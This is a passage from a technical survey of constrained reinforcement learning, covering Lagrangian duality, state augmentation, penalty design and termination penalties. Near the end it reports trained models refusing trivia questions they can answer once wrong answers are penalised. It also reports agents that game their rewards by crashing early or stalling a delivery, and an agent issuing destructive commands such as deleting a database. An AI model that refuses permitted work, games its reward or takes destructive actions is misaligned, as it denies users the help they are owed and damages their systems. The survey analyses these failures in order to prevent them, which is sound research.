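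Usually, little randomness is needed. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K constraints on long-run averages never needs to randomise in more than K states. The theorem assumes that under any fixed choice of actions the agent ends up circulating among a single set of states. The monitoring problem violates this assumption because the agent can settle in either region, and a policy without memory has to randomise in all three of the problem's states. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that M constraints require at most M actions beyond the one per state that a deterministic policy uses.

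Engineers may still not want a policy that randomises. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that it is difficult to explain or take responsibility for what a car or a website does if the action was chosen at random. But requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the reward, and it makes the problem harder to solve. If randomisation is allowed and there is a single discount factor, checking whether any policy meets the constraints is a linear programming problem, for which fast methods exist. The same check is NP-hard for deterministic policies, so no known algorithm is fast on all large problems.

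### What a zero duality gap guarantees

These examples seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. For a CMDP with budget d, the Lagrangian is

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ ≥ 0, the maximum of this expression over all policies is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because the second term never lowers the value of a policy within the budget. The designer can then look for the λ that gives the lowest upper bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the constrained optimum.

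Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin. Their proof mixes policies. For any two policies and any proportion, there is a third policy whose return and cost both lie at that proportion between theirs. Wherever the trade-off curve would dent inward, mixing therefore gives policies along the straight line across the dent. They also show that the gap stays close to zero for neural networks that can closely approximate any policy.

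For the delivery robot, the theorem gives the right value but does not identify the policy. With a budget of 0.1, the highest value of the Lagrangian is 10 − 0.9λ for λ below 4 and 6 + 0.1λ for λ above 4. This bound is lowest at λ = 4, where it equals 6.4, the same as the best permitted policy earns. But at λ = 4, a robot that enters the forbidden zone in every episode also reaches 6.4 on the Lagrangian, even though its cost is ten times the budget.

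The wanted policy lies partway along a straight stretch of the trade-off curve. Only one weight matches the slope of that stretch, and with that weight every policy on the stretch ties for the best score. In the cosine example, the wanted solution does not even tie, because x is a single fixed number and solutions cannot be mixed to fill in the curve.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so against that strategy she has no reason to play randomly. She should still do so, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own. Likewise, a policy that solves the CMDP must remain the best choice when the multiplier can change, and a fixed weight does not test for this.

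Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that one could solve the constrained problem exactly by searching for the right multiplier. Two years later, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues showed that this search can fail to produce an optimal policy. It succeeds when only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier.

The theorem on values extends to some harder settings. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that the Lagrangian and constrained problems still have the same optimal value when the agent sees only part of the state. However, the two values can differ if the constraint has to hold under every model in a range of possible ones. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example of this duality gap.

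### Making the multipliers part of the state

A common approach is to adjust the multipliers during training and keep the final policy. In the monitoring problem, this fails no matter when training stops. While λ₁ is low, the learner moves towards a policy that leaves R₁ at once, so the time spent there falls short of the requirement and λ₁ rises. Once λ₁ passes 1 and is the larger weight, the learner moves towards staying in R₁ permanently, and λ₁ falls again. The policies meet the requirements on average over all of training, but no single policy does.

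In principle, one could store all these policies and average them, but this is impractical with neural networks because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the multipliers to the policy as an extra input. During training, the learner sees many different values of the multipliers and learns the best response to each, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The multipliers then keep changing after deployment. At the end of each short period, the agent updates them by the rule

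λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η · (required share of time in Rᵢ − actual share))

where η is a step size. Each multiplier is thus a running record of how much time the agent owes a region. When the debt to R₁ is large enough, the agent stays there until it has made up the time, and then it moves on.

This works because it gives the agent a memory. A simple timetable without randomness would also solve the monitoring problem: hub, R₁, R₁, hub, R₂, R₂, and repeat. To follow it, the agent has to remember where it was last, because it visits the hub twice per round and returns by a different route each time.

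The method guarantees that, with probability one, the agent meets every requirement in the long run and its average reward differs from the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. This guarantee assumes that some policy meets all the requirements with room to spare and that the agent has learned the best response to every multiplier value. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

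Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, compared this method with fixed weights on a simulated power grid. Buildings with solar panels and batteries had to keep their average use of the grid below 27% of peak demand without putting off their own needs indefinitely. The researchers trained a separate set of agents for each of 414 combinations of two weights, one for each requirement. Only seven combinations met both requirements. They then used one of the seven with four other learning algorithms, and two exceeded the grid limit. The agents that took multipliers as an input met the requirements in every test run.

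Fixed weights could work on this task, as the seven successes show, but they were very fragile. The result also concerns constraints on long-run averages, which Amaya-Corredor and colleagues recommend for managing resources, where brief spikes do no harm. An agent can satisfy such a constraint by breaking a limit first and compensating later, so the method does not enforce a rule against collisions.

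### Why a limit of zero is different

These failures are consistent with the exact-penalty theorem, because they don't arise when the limit on violations is zero. An agent allowed no violations has no reason to take a profitable forbidden action only sometimes, since it may never take one. Massiani and colleagues point out that deleting every action that leads out of the viability kernel leaves an ordinary unconstrained problem. That problem has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state and does not depend on where episodes start.

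Zero violations is an endpoint of the trade-off curve. The delivery robot's best safe policy earns a reward of 6 with zero violations, and the curve rises from there with a slope of 4. Any steeper line touches the curve only at this endpoint, so every weight above 4 selects the right policy.

A fixed weight can sometimes enforce a positive budget. If the trade-off curve bends smoothly, each point on it has its own slope, so each budget has its own weight. For example, suppose a robot chooses its speed and earns a reward of 2√w for w units of wear. With a weight of λ on wear, the best w is 1/λ². A budget of 0.25 then requires a weight of exactly 2, and a weight of 1.8 leads to wear 23% over budget. By contrast, any weight above a threshold will enforce a rule against all violations.

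A designer can also replace the average with a cap on each episode. If the agent's state includes a count of its violations so far, any state with a count above 25 can be treated as a failure, and a large penalty on those states can be exact. This is stricter than an average of 25, since an episode with few violations no longer makes up for one with more than 25.

### Penalties and accountability

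Ramirez and colleagues worry that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, and this concern applies whatever the shape of the curve. They add that a stated limit, unlike a weight, is a true-or-false claim about the finished model, so other people can check, report and dispute it. If a developer penalises a classifier for treating two groups differently and then reports only its accuracy, anyone could still measure the difference in treatment, but there would be no stated limit to compare it with.

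They restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements. They accept penalties for soft preferences, for regularisers (terms that keep a model simple) and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations. They concede that constrained training can oscillate, and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data, which can also happen with penalties.

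These exemptions matter for hard constraints in reinforcement learning because a penalty on every violation, with a limit of zero, is a penalty on the excess. The cosine example is therefore not evidence against such a penalty. The accountability argument still applies, because the penalised reward looks the same whether the weight is above or below the threshold. A designer can partly answer this objection by publishing the limit and testing the finished policy against it, but the training itself will not reveal that the weight is too low.

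## What the penalty measures and when it is charged

The designer of a penalised reward r − λc must choose what the cost c measures and when to subtract the penalty λc. If overloaded lorries leave a depot, c could be 1, the number of overloaded lorries, or the excess weight in tonnes. The designer could subtract the penalty immediately or at the end of the day. When the limit is zero violations, all of these choices can lead to the same optimal policy if λ is large enough. However, they rank solutions that break the rule differently, which matters early in training, when a learner may produce only such solutions.

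### Counting violations and measuring them

Suppose a company has three lorries, each with a capacity of 10 tonnes, and a learner proposes four delivery plans. The last three columns show the penalised reward when a penalty weight of 10 applies to each infeasible plan, each overloaded lorry and each tonne of overload, respectively.

| Plan | Task reward | Overloads (tonnes) | Yes/no | Per lorry | Per tonne |
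|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | −40 |
| B | 22 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 12 | −8 | 7 |
| C | 24 | 2, 2, 0 | 14 | 4 | −16 |
| D | 18 | none | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The feasible plan, D, comes first in every column, but the order of the other three changes. The yes/no penalty is the same for all three, so C ranks highest of them because of its task reward. With the count, A ranks highest because it overloads only one lorry, though by the largest amount. With the penalty per tonne, B ranks highest because it is the closest to being feasible. A larger weight would not change any of these orders. If a GRPO learner drew a group of A, B and C, the plan it reinforced most would therefore depend on which measure was used.

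With the yes/no charge, a learner gains nothing by fixing two of the three overloads in B. The count rewards fixing each lorry, but not taking 5 of the 6 excess tonnes off the lorry in A. It also encourages the learner to put the excess on one lorry, because moving the second overload in C onto the first lorry raises the penalised reward from 4 to 14, although the total overload stays the same.

The per-tonne penalty gives credit for every partial repair, but it is small near the limit. An overload of 10 kilograms incurs a penalty of only 0.1, which a learner with noisy estimates may not detect. A designer can also add a fixed penalty for any violation, which keeps the credit for partial repairs and penalizes small violations heavily.

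Adding up different kinds of violation also loses information. In Safety Gymnasium, the suite of simulated robot tasks, the cost can combine entering hazard zones, touching vases and knocking them about. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained one agent on the combined cost and another on the three separate costs. On a driving task, the agent trained on separate costs, with a budget of 15 for each, got a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The agent trained on the combined cost got a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

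### Charging at each step or at the end

If the penalty is applied at every step, the total grows the longer a violation lasts. This gives the delivery robot a reason to leave the forbidden zone quickly, whereas a penalty applied only on entry gives it no such reason once it is inside.

Some requirements concern only the final state, such as a battery having to be at least half full at midnight. A single penalty at midnight matches this rule exactly, but the learner receives it long after the actions that caused the violation, and discounting shrinks it. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025), which is about shifting electricity use to better times, replaces this single penalty with a series that begins earlier. From a chosen activation time onwards, the agent receives a penalty at every step equal to λ times the square of the current violation.

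This gives continuous feedback, but it also changes the problem. If the penalty activates at 8 pm, the agent loses reward for a battery that is 30% full at 9 pm, even if there is plenty of time left to charge it. The agent may then buy electricity earlier than it needs to, at a higher price. A later activation time reduces this distortion but leaves the agent less time to respond.

It is possible to give feedback at every step without changing the total. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep a running total z of the violation so far and change the reward at each step to

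r + Φ(z before the step) − Φ(z after the step)

where Φ is a function that never decreases as z rises, and Φ(0) = 0. A step that adds to the total costs the agent reward, and a step that works some of it off earns a refund. Over a whole run that starts at z = 0, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the sum of the task rewards minus Φ of the final total. The agent therefore pays exactly what it would have paid in a single charge at the end.

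The shape of Φ determines how much each further unit of violation adds to the penalty. Yu and colleagues use a Huber potential, which is quadratic up to a chosen point and linear beyond it. If the linear part starts at z = 10 and has a slope of 5, the first unit of violation adds 0.25, the tenth adds 4.75 and every later unit adds 5. If the curve stayed quadratic, the hundredth unit would add about 50.

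Bounding the penalties helps to prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost during learning and the accumulated violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The result applies to problems with finitely many states and a constraint on a long-run average, so it doesn't cover a rule against collisions.

### Charging only past a limit

Other hard limits apply to a total that can only grow. For example, an electric car may use energy freely as long as the battery lasts until the next charging station. If the agent cannot observe how much it has used, it cannot tell whether the next unit will exceed the limit. State augmentation solves this by adding the running total to the agent's observations.

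Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z. It starts at the limit d, and after each step with cost c it becomes

z ← (z − c)/γ

The division accounts for discounting, because the problem's limit applies to the discounted sum of costs. The agent receives the ordinary reward while z is at or above zero. Once z falls below zero, the agent instead receives −n at every step, where n is a large constant.

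For deterministic problems, they show that an infinite n gives the same optimal policies as the constrained problem. With a finite n, the optimal policy depends only on the current state and the remaining budget, and the optimal values approach those for an infinite n as n grows. The method changes only the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. The limit is the starting value of z, so training with many starting values can produce one policy for a range of limits.

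Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that their agent did substantially worse with a discounted running total, which includes the division by γ, than with a plain one. Benchmarks usually set limits on undiscounted totals, and the division inflates early costs. With γ = 0.99, one unit of cost on the first step counts as about 152 units after 500 steps, so the network has to handle a much wider range of inputs.

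They also criticise the flat penalty. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives −n at every step whatever it does. A violation of one unit is penalised as much as a violation of a hundred, so the agent has no reason to limit further damage.

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) make the penalty proportional to the cost. There is no penalty while the accumulated cost stays within the limit. On the step that crosses the limit, the penalty is λ times the accumulated cost, and on each later step it is λ times that step's cost. They divide every penalty by γᵗ, where t is the step number, to cancel the discounting. The return of an episode with total cost D therefore falls by exactly λD if D is above the limit, and is unchanged otherwise.

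This gives a bound on the probability of violation. Let Ψ\* be the best return without any constraint, and Ψ₀ the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit c_max. The optimal penalised policy exceeds the limit with probability at most α if

λ ≥ (Ψ\* − Ψ₀) / (α · c_max)

The best policy that never exceeds the limit incurs no charge, so the optimal penalised policy must score at least Ψ₀. Its task return is at most Ψ\*, so its expected charge is at most Ψ\* − Ψ₀. Every violating episode incurs a charge of more than λ · c_max, so this bound limits how often violations can happen.

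If the unconstrained optimum is 10, the safe optimum is 6 and the limit is 4, then λ = 100 keeps the probability of violation at or below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires λ = 1,000. The designer would need to know both optimal returns to use the formula, and the formula gives no finite λ when the limit is zero.

A variant with a constant penalty can handle a limit of zero. It penalizes every violating episode by the same amount, whatever the size or timing of the violation, and the probability of violation is at most (Ψ\* − Ψ₀)/(λT), where T is the length of the episode. A third version penalizes only the excess over the limit, which bounds the expected excess by (Ψ\* − Ψ₀)/λ.

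Any policy that is optimal under the constant charge also solves a problem that limits the probability of violation, and any policy that is optimal under the excess charge solves one that limits the expected excess. In both cases λ determines the limit, so a designer who starts with a particular limit may find that no λ matches it exactly, as with the fixed weights for positive budgets.

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, a later version of the paper, Jiang, Mai and colleagues compare this approach with penalising every unit of cost. Their example has a cost limit of 4 and three routes. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. If the agent is penalised only when it exceeds the limit, it prefers the third route once 8 − 5λ is less than 3, so the penalty weight λ must be above 1. Penalising all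 costs also lowers the value of the permitted third route, to 3 − 3λ, so λ must be above 2.5.

They require the policy to give each route a probability of at least 10%, so even their "safe" policy exceeds the limit in a fifth of episodes. They count it as safe because its average cost is below 4. They call the *Sauté RL* solution, which always takes the third route, too conservative, but it is the only correct solution under a hard constraint.

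### The jump at the limit

Penalizing the whole past total at once makes the reward jump. Suppose the limit is 25 and λ is 1. An episode with a total cost of 25 incurs no penalty, but the next unit of cost brings a penalty of 26. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that the value function has to reproduce this jump, which is difficult for a neural network because its outputs usually change smoothly. The correction for discounting makes the jump larger. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 26 at step 500 becomes nearly 4,000. *Sauté RL* also has a jump at the limit, from the ordinary reward to −n.

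The version that penalizes only the excess has a much smaller jump, since the first unit over the limit lowers the reward by λ rather than 26λ. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the same measure of excess but keep it out of the reward. One network estimates the distribution of future task rewards, and another estimates that of future costs. The learner combines the two only when it updates the policy, using a Lagrange multiplier. With a single combined reward, by contrast, any change in λ makes the learned values out of date.

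They tested the choice of measure on a driving task with a budget of 25. An agent that had to keep its average cost within the budget exceeded 25 in 36% of episodes and earned a return of 34.0. An otherwise identical agent with a constraint on the excess exceeded it in 9% of episodes, and its return was only slightly lower, at 33.3. An agent trained with the excess constraint for that budget alone exceeded it in 0.7% of episodes but earned 30.1. None of these agents satisfies the budget as a hard constraint, but the measure of violation clearly had a large effect on how often they exceeded it.

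### When one gain dwarfs the others

If every feasible solution must score higher than every infeasible one, removing a violation has to be worth more than any improvement in quality. The rewards can then differ by several orders of magnitude. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in local search, which starts with a poor solution and improves it through small changes. In the paper's version of the travelling salesman problem, the search can insert a missing city into the tour or reorder the cities already in it. The agent chooses which type of change to try next.

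Their basic reward is the reduction in a score, which is the length of the tour plus a penalty for missing cities. Like the penalties of Yu and colleagues, these rewards add up to the difference between the first and last scores, so only the final solution matters. This is ideal in theory, but in practice the large rewards dominate the training of a neural network, which then estimates either the large values or the small ones accurately, but not both.

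Suppose that the network minimizes squared error, and that inserting a city is worth 10,000 while reordering the tour is worth 10. A 1% error on the first value is 100, or 10,000 when squared. Ignoring the second value gives a squared error of only 100. The network therefore reduces its error more by slightly refining the first estimate than by learning the second.

To bring the values closer together, Molinghen and colleagues tried the reward

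max(0, log₁₀(reduction in score))

A reduction of 10,000 now earns 4 and a reduction of 10 earns 1, but the rewards no longer add up to the total improvement. Three reductions of 10 earn 3 in total, while a single reduction of 100 earns 2. Splitting an improvement of 100 into ten equal steps raises its reward from 2 to 10, so an agent that adds up future rewards has an incentive to improve the solution slowly. Any improvement of 1 or less earns nothing.

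Simple bandit algorithms, which estimate only the immediate reward of each type of change, did at least as well with the logarithmic reward as with one that combined improvement and computing time. Deep reinforcement learning showed no clear pattern. On a pickup-and-delivery problem, double deep Q-network (DDQN), an algorithm that chooses actions directly from estimated values, stalled about 33% away from the best known solutions with the logarithmic reward. With the combined reward, it did about as well as most other methods.

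The raw reward caused more serious trouble for this algorithm. The researchers left it out of the comparison on the two routing problems because the best settings they found made it choose almost entirely at random. PPO did best on a car-assembly problem, where it used the raw reward. The score there counts only violations, so it includes no small gains in quality that large penalties could mask. This fits the explanation based on scale, but the problems also differ in other ways.

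Scaling also causes difficulties for methods with stronger guarantees. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its optimal policy is safe if K, the factor multiplying the safety margin, is large enough. The paper recommends setting K as high as is practical, but warns that a large K can make the computation unstable.

### Ending the episode

Another way to penalise a violation is to end the episode, so that the agent loses all its future reward. The size of this penalty depends on how much reward remains, so it can be large early in an episode but is zero on the last step. If the remaining rewards are negative, ending the episode benefits the agent.

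Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 unit of reward per step until it delivers the parcel, which takes 30 steps. It could crash after 5 steps, which ends the episode with a penalty of 10. Without discounting, delivering gives −30 and crashing gives −15, so the optimal policy is to crash. The penalty would have to exceed 25 to prevent this. Designers often subtract a little reward at each step to make an agent hurry, but this can make failing early more rewarding than finishing the task.

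Positive rewards have the opposite effect. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step without a crash and 20 for delivering the parcel, which also ends the episode. Delivering after 30 steps earns 50. If the time limit is 100 steps, the robot can earn 120 by wandering around and delivering on the last step.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever.

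Death has a value of zero, so the agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than zero, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 is enough to switch the agent from the first behaviour to the second, because the value of death stays at zero. In an endless task without death, subtracting a constant from every reward would not affect the agent's choices.

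A designer can prevent this by giving termination an explicit value. If the lowest reward is −1 per step, a final penalty of 1/(1 − γ) makes termination as bad as receiving −1 forever. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this penalty to train a safety filter, a policy that corrects the actions of another policy. The filter earns 1 for each safe step, and the episode ends with the penalty when the system leaves the safe set. Each value then gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. With γ = 0.99, for example, a value of zero means that the expected time to failure is at least 69 steps.

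Termination can be partial. In Constraints as Terminations, a violation removes a fraction δ of the current and all later rewards, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. For each constraint, the method divides the violation by a running estimate of the largest recent violation, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability. δ is the largest of these numbers. For example, with a maximum of 25%, a single violation half as large as the running estimate gives a δ of 12.5%.

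*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses this method partly because it needs little tuning. Dividing by the running estimate makes forces, angles and speeds comparable. Taking the maximum rather than the sum lets designers add constraints without adjusting the others. The disadvantage is similar to that of the yes/no penalty. While one violation is severe, milder violations of other constraints do not increase the penalty.

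In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. They set the maximum probability at 25% for soft constraints, such as limits on joint speed, and warn that an optimal policy will still break these when the extra reward outweighs the penalty. For hard constraints, such as not falling over, the maximum is 100%. They write that any hard violation removes all later reward, but their formula does this only when the violation is at least as large as the running estimate.

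They also found a problem with negative rewards. Robot designers usually subtract small amounts for power use and jerky movement. If the task reward is r and the power penalty is p, a violation changes the reward to

(1 − δ)(r − p)

so it reduces the power penalty as well as the task reward. With r = 1 and p = 3, a δ of 0.5 raises the reward from −2 to −1. Even when r is larger than p, the agent loses less by violating the constraint than it would without the power penalty. Forceful movements make this especially harmful, because they use more power and are also more likely to break the limits on torque and speed. The robot then gets a discount on the power penalty just when it breaks those limits.

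*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the same fault in a simpler scheme that multiplies the reward by zero after a violation. A negative reward then rises to zero, and a second violation adds no further penalty. The paper also rejects subtracting a penalty when rewards have no upper limit, because a large enough reward could always outweigh the penalty. It instead uses separate value functions, one for reward and one for violations.

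Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues kept the multiplication and made every reward term non-negative. They replaced the penalty for power use P with a reward proportional to exp(−P/μ), where μ is a constant. This reward is largest when the robot uses no power and falls towards zero as power use rises. Because no term is negative, a violation can only reduce the total reward. The trained robot broke no hard constraints, and it spent up to ten times less time violating soft constraints than a robot trained without any. These comparisons varied the constraints rather than the form of the rewards, so they do not show how much the non-negative terms contributed.

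The exponential reward has weaknesses too. It is nearly flat at high power, so doubling the power from 3μ to 6μ lowers the reward by only about 5% of its maximum. It is also highest at zero power, so a robot that stands still receives the full reward for saving power without attempting the task.

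## Policies that avoid violations by doing nothing

The inaction trap is a learned policy that avoids penalties by not attempting the task. Many learners converge to such a policy. For example, a delivery robot that never moves breaks no rules and usually scores zero, which is less than it would score for a finished delivery but more than for a failed attempt with a penalty.

A policy can get stuck doing nothing even when doing nothing isn't optimal. A fully skilled delivery robot earns more reward by taking the permitted route than by waiting, at any λ, but a robot in training doesn't yet complete every route it starts, so waiting may earn it more.

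### When practice pays

Suppose that the robot is still clumsy. When it tries the permitted route, it completes it with probability s and earns 6. Otherwise it strays into the forbidden zone, pays λ and earns nothing. Cutting through the zone on purpose takes no skill, so it still yields 10 − λ, and waiting still yields 0. On average, an attempt at the permitted route is worth

6s − λ(1 − s)

This beats waiting if it is above zero, which means that λ must be below 6s/(1 − s). It beats cutting through if it is above 10 − λ, which rearranges to λ > 10/s − 6. Practising the permitted route is therefore the best-paid choice only when

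10/s − 6 < λ < 6s/(1 − s)

| Skill s | λ must be above | λ must be below | Does any λ work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 | No |
| 0.625 | 10 | 10 | No |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 14 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 24 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 54 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 4.1 | 594 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | no limit | Yes |

At a skill of 0.625 or less, no penalty makes practice the best choice. For example, at s = 0.5 and λ = 5, an attempt earns 0.5 on average, while the shortcut earns 5. At λ = 20, an attempt loses 7 on average, so waiting is better because it earns 0. In both cases, the optimal policy is to complete the permitted route every time and earn 6, but the robot cannot do that yet and can only learn to by practising.

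This calculation assumes that the learner favours whichever action currently yields the most reward, and the penalised reward doesn't count the skill gained from an attempt. Real learners keep trying other actions for a while and learn from the successes and failures. They escape if their skill rises faster than their attempts die out. For example, a robot that starts at s = 0.6 with λ = 10 escapes if it gets past s = 0.625 before it stops practising, because the window is non-empty above that level and every non-empty window contains a weight of 10.

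### A small charge that stopped all exploration

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen show how small a penalty can be enough to make an agent do nothing. They used MysteryPath, a grid with a visible goal and an invisible path leading to it. An agent that steps off the path falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember what it finds. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In one variant, each step off the path also gives a penalty of 1/128. Episodes last at most 128 steps, so the penalties in an episode can never add up to more than 1.

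They trained six types of network with PPO, five with a memory and one without, using ten random seeds for each. Some agents also received one of two exploration bonuses. The bonus called E3B pays for observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode, and NovelD pays for moving somewhere more novel, but only on the first visit in an episode. The success rates were:

| Training reward | Five networks with memory | Network without memory |
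|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 14–20% | 6% |
| Goal and charge | 0% | 0% |
| Goal, charge and E3B | 17–58% | 0% |
| Goal, charge and NovelD | 13–59% | 1% |

With the penalty but no bonus, the agents soon stopped falling. Until time ran out, they wandered at random over squares they had found to be safe, and they never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Because they never received the reward for reaching it, they had not misjudged the goal's value. With a bonus, all the runs that Malegaonkar and colleagues list individually first succeeded within 10,000 steps.

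Falls are avoidable, so the theoretical optimum is unchanged for an agent that already knows the path. Any real agent has to search for the path and will fall a few times, but this reduces its return only slightly. One of the better networks fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05, and reached the goal in more than half of its episodes. Attempting the task is clearly worth more than the zero that an agent gets for staying safe by doing nothing.

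Early in training, an agent gets more reward by doing nothing than by attempting the task. An agent that falls 30 times in an episode loses 0.23 in reward, so even without discounting it would have to reach the goal in more than 23% of episodes to make up for the falls. Without a bonus, no network reached the goal in more than 20% of episodes, even when falls carried no penalty.

Both bonuses brought the best networks back to roughly the success rates they had with a bonus and no charge. E3B's bonus was about 2.6 times the charge per step and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, so outweighing the charge does not explain why both worked.

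This behaviour can also arise without a penalty. In another variant, the researchers replaced the penalty with a tiny reward for returning to squares the agents had already visited. An agent could collect at most 0.16 this way, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, but the success rate of the networks with memory fell to between 2% and 7%.

A similar penalty did no such damage in a second task, where the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a place to rest without penalty, although their appendix describes an action in that task that carries no penalty. A simpler explanation is that guessing works half the time. The agent loses about 0.02 over a walk of 20 moves and gains 0.5 on average from a guess, so even an unskilled attempt has a positive expected return.

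### Refusing questions that a model can answer

Language models can learn to avoid violations by declining to answer when wrong answers bring a penalty and refusals do not. A common scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82% for λ = 4.5.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under this rule on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. On 500 other easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. The model had kept its knowledge, since it was still right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced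 it to answer.

The refusals spread because one network handles all the questions. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.73 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.95. An update that changes the general tendency to answer follows the average of the two, which is −1.61, so the model answers fewer easy questions as well. As a check, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged, and the median probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

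Once a model has stopped answering, it is difficult to get it to start again. If the model answers with probability p, the reward's effect on the tendency to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this pull shrinks by the same factor. Developers can't see the problem in the reward curve either, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress.

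A policy that stops answering can later recover. In a single run with a model of 7 billion parameters, the probability of answering collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more, so stopping training at step 5,000 would have left a model that refused almost everything. The probability then recovered, and by the end the median was back at 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65.

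GRPO makes the size of the penalty matter less. If seven of eight attempts are refusals and one is an answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. A model that rarely answers therefore learns to answer questions it gets right more than half the time, even if λ was chosen to make it refuse below 82%. Once several answers appear in each group, the size of λ matters again, and the penalty pushes the model back towards refusing. On questions it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, the model ends up answering very roughly once per group.

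For a delivery robot that nearly always waits, this means that GRPO reinforces practice whenever s is above 0.5, even with a penalty of 1,000. The window for λ describes a learner that compares average rewards, and normalisation can change where it lies. (The language-model runs did not use this division, so it cannot have caused the refusals.)

### A penalty with no reward for finishing

The delivery robot, the MysteryPath agents and the trivia models could all earn task reward by acting. If the designer leaves out the task reward, doing nothing is optimal, so a learner that finds this policy has made no mistake.

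*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested this with a 30-billion-parameter language model that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The only signal was a penalty for steps that produced an error. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting no steps. When a credit for useful steps was added, one run out of three avoided this. With three other signals that contained no penalty, the model kept working in every run.

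Their main method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a penalty for each forbidden action. They tested it on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
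| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not reduce its violations by becoming passive. But neither version could do much of the work, so the experiment does not show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under the penalty. An average of 0.66 violations per episode is also far from satisfying a hard constraint.

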